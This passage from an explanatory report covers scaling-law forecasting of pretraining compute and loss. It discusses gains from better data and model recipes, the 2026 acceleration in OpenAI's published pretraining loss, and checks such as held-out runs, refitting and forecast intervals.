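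Patel and Han combined published model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs. At that scale, better text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced compute by a factor of about 44. A forecast from the 2019 recipe would therefore overstate the compute a 2025 developer needs for a given score by about that factor.

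These gains may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful text filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare, while many model improvements mainly make large-scale training possible. Both effects would make a small-scale comparison overstate the benefit of better data relative to better models.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the same problem with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might need 1.1 times less compute than a standard model at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times less at 10^25. If the gain follows a power law through those points and below them, the design is worse than the standard one under about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. A developer who tested it on a ladder below that level would reject it. A gain that grows from rung to rung is the warning sign, but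 averaging over the ladder hides it, so the developer should fit a trend to the gain and train both recipes at the largest feasible size.

### The 2026 pretraining-loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own base models, which gave outsiders a rare view of changes to training recipes at the frontier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use loss, which it calls log-perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the two terms mean the same thing.

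In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A standard scaling law predicts the reverse. If L = E + K·C^(−g) and compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year. With g = 0.178 and fourfold growth, each year's fall is 78% of the previous year's. The speed of the fall is proportional to the reducible loss, L − E, and to the logarithm of the growth factor. For compute alone to make the loss fall 7.1 times faster, compute growth would have to jump from fourfold a year to about 19,000-fold, and more once the shrinking reducible loss is included.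 So either the constants in the law changed, compute did not grow steadily, or the measurements are misleading.

There is some evidence for each explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once, along with compute it had not yet used. The bend would then reflect OpenAI catching up. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

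The early losses support an uneven decline. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop equals 3.6 years of decline at the slow rate. The straight line for 2022 to 2025 therefore averages a sharp drop and a long plateau. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at about 0.76 that OpenAI reported in November 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

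Measurement problems could also explain part of the plateau. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that the figures may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and the loss per token rises by 5%, from 0.91 to 0.96. This would hide more than two years of progress at the slow rate. The held-out sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

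Recipe changes nevertheless account for much of the improvement. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOPs. Neither company's record plots loss against compute, which Raschka says he would still love to see. On such a plot, a change of recipe would appear as a shift from one curve to another, and extra compute as movement along a curve.

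A scaling law predicts only the gain from more compute if nothing else changes, which is less than people often want from it when forecasting AI progress. A forecast of 2026 models from a 2023 law would have missed the improvements in data, architecture and optimizers, as well as everything that happens after pretraining.

Extrapolating the recent trend in loss is also unreliable. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the fast rate, a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4, and almost three years at the slow rate. Pachocki also thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, which would make all three rates too slow. Choosing a rate requires judging why the loss trend changed slope in 2026, which no fit to small runs can determine.

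### Checks before trusting a forecast

**Holding out the largest feasible run.** One check is to fit the law to the other runs, forecast the held-out run and compare the miss with the variation between repeated runs. This catches gross errors in the formula, but a pass is weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier ladder of five runs from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, with a target at 10^22, slight curvature makes the final forecast miss by almost seven times as much as the held-out forecast. With noise of 0.9% in the reducible loss, the held-out miss is clearly distinguishable from noise only once the error at the target reaches about 3% of the total loss. The held-out run should also match the target in passes over the text, tokens per parameter and training recipe.

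Refitting without the smallest runs can help show whether they distort the fit, at the expense of only some precision. If the exponent or the forecast moves steadily in one direction as more small runs are dropped, the small models are probably following a different law from the large ones. The developer should then fit only the larger models, even though the standard error rises. If the forecast only jumps back and forth, the cause is more likely noise, and the small runs should stay in the fit.

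Formulas that agree within the range of the data can still give different forecasts at the target, as with the 1.1% gap between the power law and the law with an upper limit. Comparing the forecasts of two or three formulas with different assumptions about the floor, overfitting and the upper limit can reveal such differences. Fitting them takes almost no compute, even from many starting points.

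A forecast should come with an interval and a statement of what the interval covers. *Practical Scaling Laws* refitted each formula to 200 random resamples of the runs. For Muennighoff and colleagues' formula on the runs with the 2020-style schedule, the forecast error had a median of 8.3% and ranged from 2.3% to 12.5% across resamples. Resampling shows how much a forecast depends on particular runs, but it doesn't reveal an error that every resample shares. The paper also describes conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the forecast errors on held-out runs. The interval should be at least wide enough to include the forecasts of all the formulas that fit about equally well. It should be reported with a description of the training recipe, since a change of recipe can move the loss outside any interval fitted to the old one.
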